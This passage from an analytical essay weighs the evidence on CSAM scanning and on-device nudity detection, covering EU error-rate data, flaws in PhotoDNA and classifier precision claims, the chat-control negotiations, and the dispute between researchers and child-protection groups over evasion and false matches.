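The most extensive field record is the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning for child abuse in private messages. The Commission relied on figures from the companies and national governments. Three companies gave usable error rates, but each calculated them differently.

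| Company | Wrong flags, 2023 | Wrong flags, 2024 | What counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Human reviewers did not confirm the match |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Meta restored the item after an appeal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Moderators took no action on suspected grooming |

Meta's rate leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, so the true rate is probably higher. LinkedIn reported no errors, but it had found only three items in two years. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

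All of these rates are shares of what the companies flagged, so they exclude any picture that evaded detection and would count a forced match as an ordinary mistake. Totals over time can't reveal evasion either. The number of images, videos and other files in NCMEC's reports about the EU fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, but less sharing, more encryption and more evasion could each have caused that.

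For PhotoDNA, the Commission repeats Farid's 2019 estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's later tests on faces have put in doubt. It also describes a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, as having "a 99% precision rate", and takes this to mean that 0.1% of harmless pictures trigger a false alarm. But precision is the share of flags that are right, which depends on how common abuse material is. Even if the classifier caught all abuse material, the two figures could both be true only if about one in 11 of the pictures it checked showed abuse.

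The share of abuse material is far lower in real messages. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless items would have raised about 9.6 million false alarms on these items, roughly 370 for each one that Microsoft identified. It would also have found some new material that Microsoft missed, but surely not enough to match the number of false alarms.

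The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning is proportionate, though it saw no indications that the scanning is disproportionate.

In Britain, Ofcom proposed in 2024 to audit detection tools for technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability before accrediting them, and asked whether to add independent performance tests. A robustness check could include crafted inputs, but these standards are for tools that find terrorist and child abuse content on online services, not for a phone maker's nudity screen. A feasibility study that Ofcom commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC in 2025 examined how an accreditation scheme might work, but did not measure any nudity detector's performance.

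When the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced its plan to block nudity on children's phones, it cited no evaluation of the technology. The government has shown interest in one existing product, HarmBlock, from the British company SafeToNet. Muir notes in *The evangelicals who want to control kids' mobile phones* that the Home Office described HarmBlock as software that stops the camera from taking pictures if it detects a child, although the software is supposed to detect nudity, not age.

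The phone maker HMD gives HarmBlock's accuracy as "up to 95%", based on SafeToNet's own tests with explicit and neutral content (HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?*). If the software were 95% accurate on both kinds, it would miss one in 20 explicit pictures and block one in 20 harmless ones. The figure does not cover deliberate attempts to fool the software. SafeToNet lists blurred, cropped, compressed and partly hidden pictures among the difficulties (SafeToNet's *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content*), and the Chinese advertisers had already blurred and covered parts of their pictures in 2018.

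### The European negotiations

The Commission proposed a permanent law against online child abuse in May 2022. Critics call it "chat control" because it would have allowed authorities to order scanning even on encrypted services. The European Parliament and the member states have since rejected that part. In June 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org published leaked minutes showing that negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law (*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*).

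Temporary EU rules let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports that the rules exclude messaging services on which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the words "will be" rule out checking a message just before the phone encrypts it.

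The permanent law is still under negotiation. Parliament's negotiators want to limit scanning to known material and individual users, with a judge's approval (*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, wants to make voluntary scanning permanent. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

### What the scientists' letters argue

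Scientists have sent the EU institutions five open letters about the CSAM scanning proposal since July 2023. The September 2025 letter had nearly 500 signatories, including Preneel, who later helped test PhotoDNA. They warned that minor alterations get images past the best detectors, and that evasion tactics would change quickly if scanning became mandatory (Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). They also called on-device scanning a "single point of failure" that malware could exploit (heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*).

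The letter of 1 December 2026 began with 594 signatories (The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*) and soon had 629 (Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?*). It criticises scanning for known material more strongly than earlier letters did, citing the new studies of PhotoDNA. The signatories argue that offenders can easily evade perceptual hashes and that targeted attacks could lead to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users (F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*). They find the latest draft ambiguous about encrypted apps, despite the provisional agreement in June (elDiarioAR's *Denuncian que el plan de la UE contra el abuso infantil amenaza*).

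Deryck and colleagues' attacks on PhotoDNA support the claim that evasion is possible, but they do not show how many offenders would attempt it.

The claim about hundreds of thousands of false accusations requires more assumptions, because an attacker would have to get matching pictures into all those accounts. Under the temporary rules, companies may report a suspected case to the authorities only after a person has confirmed it, and that person would see that a crafted picture was harmless. Innocent users are therefore better protected from police inquiries than from platforms that suspend accounts before anyone has reviewed the pictures.

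The signatories say that nobody can build a reliable system for detecting unknown material and grooming "with error rates below a few percent" (TechRadar's *Chat Control*). Raising the detection threshold can bring the false alarm rate below that, but Microsoft's numbers show that even 0.1% is too high when a company scans everyone's messages.

### How child protection groups reply

TechRadar reports that Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, has dismissed such objections as "misconceptions" about how detection works. His colleague Hannah Swirsky argues that the problem is too large for scanning to cover only individual suspects.

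A more detailed reply came from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that searches the web for known abuse images and asks companies to remove them. In *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, its director of IT answers the 2023 letter point by point. The charity detects tens of thousands of images a day with perceptual hashes and adapts when offenders try to evade detection. In its view, a safeguard is worthwhile if it makes abuse harder, even if some people get around it.

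The charity compares someone who forces a false match to someone who pulls a fire alarm for fun, whom society punishes without getting rid of its fire brigades. It adds that crafting a false match without the list of codes takes far more work than pulling an alarm. This is still partly true. The attack has since become quick, but it requires the code of a listed picture.

The charity also fairly objects that the scientists never say in their 2023 letter how many errors they would accept, and give no basis for predicting millions of errors a day. The charity was right about Apple, too. The signatories had claimed that Apple withdrew its photo scanning within two weeks, partly because people had already manipulated it, but Apple took four weeks and later gave other reasons.

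The charity's argument that phones can protect a scanner without secrecy is weaker. It points out that breaking the protections of an up-to-date iPhone is difficult, but this only hinders someone who wants to tamper with the phone, not someone who uses it to test altered pictures.

The two sides also disagree about whether scanning on a phone weakens encryption. The charity sees no technical link between scanning and encryption, since the encryption still works. The scientists object that people use encryption so that only the recipient learns what they send, and a scanner that reports to someone else defeats that purpose. Much of this dispute does not apply to tools such as Apple's and Google's, which blur a picture without reporting it to anyone.

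Even a screen that reports nothing can have security flaws. HMD's Fuse, a phone for children that British ministers had promoted, went off sale in 2026 after serious vulnerabilities were found in its safeguarding system. A researcher said the flaws could reveal a child's live location and let someone disable the protections (Cowburn, 2026, *Nudity scanning tech will leave us more exposed*). This supports the scientists' general worry, but one product does not show that every on-device screen would have such flaws.

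### Determined attackers and everyone else

Much of the disagreement arises because some claims concern determined attackers and others concern ordinary users. A group of technologists made both kinds of claim in CDT's *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023). They accepted that perceptual hashes can find known images despite slight changes, including some meant to avoid detection, but wrote that "determined parties" can easily get around the technology.

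There is plenty of evidence that many offenders make little effort to evade detection. In 2025, Europol processed 1.1 million reports from NCMEC for 24 European countries (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). Reports fell when the legal basis for scanning lapsed in 2021, according to IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026). If most offenders had already been evading the screens, switching off some of the screens would have made little difference to the number of reports.

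The Canadian charity's tens of thousands of images a day are weaker evidence on this point. The charity searches the open and dark web, including sites whose operators may not screen anything. People who post on those sites have no reason to alter their pictures, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if every phone checked every picture.

Both sides expect offenders to react to screening. The IWF describes some as "displaced to harder-to-reach environments" and warns that they may return to mainstream platforms if detection stops. The charity considers keeping them away a success because fewer people come across the material and victims' pictures spread less widely. The scientists see this avoidance as a reason to doubt that scanning would catch the worst offenders. Neither side has published figures on how many offenders move, stop or start altering their pictures.

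Nobody knows how long the divide between skilled and unskilled people would last if on-device screening were mandatory. An unskilled person can use an edit or an altered picture that a skilled person has prepared, as the Chinese advertisers did on a large scale. At present, few people have a reason to seek such help because adults can leave on-device screening off.

The case for blocking nudity on children's phones rests mostly on users who are not attackers. The IWF supports such blocking (IWF's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026)), and in 2024 it found that 91% of reports contained pictures or videos that children had made of themselves. Reports of sexual extortion to its service for young people rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025. A child being extorted is unlikely to craft an adversarial example, and a well-timed warning or block may be enough. But the child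 may be following instructions from an adult who has done this many times and can pass on a workaround that succeeded with a previous victim.
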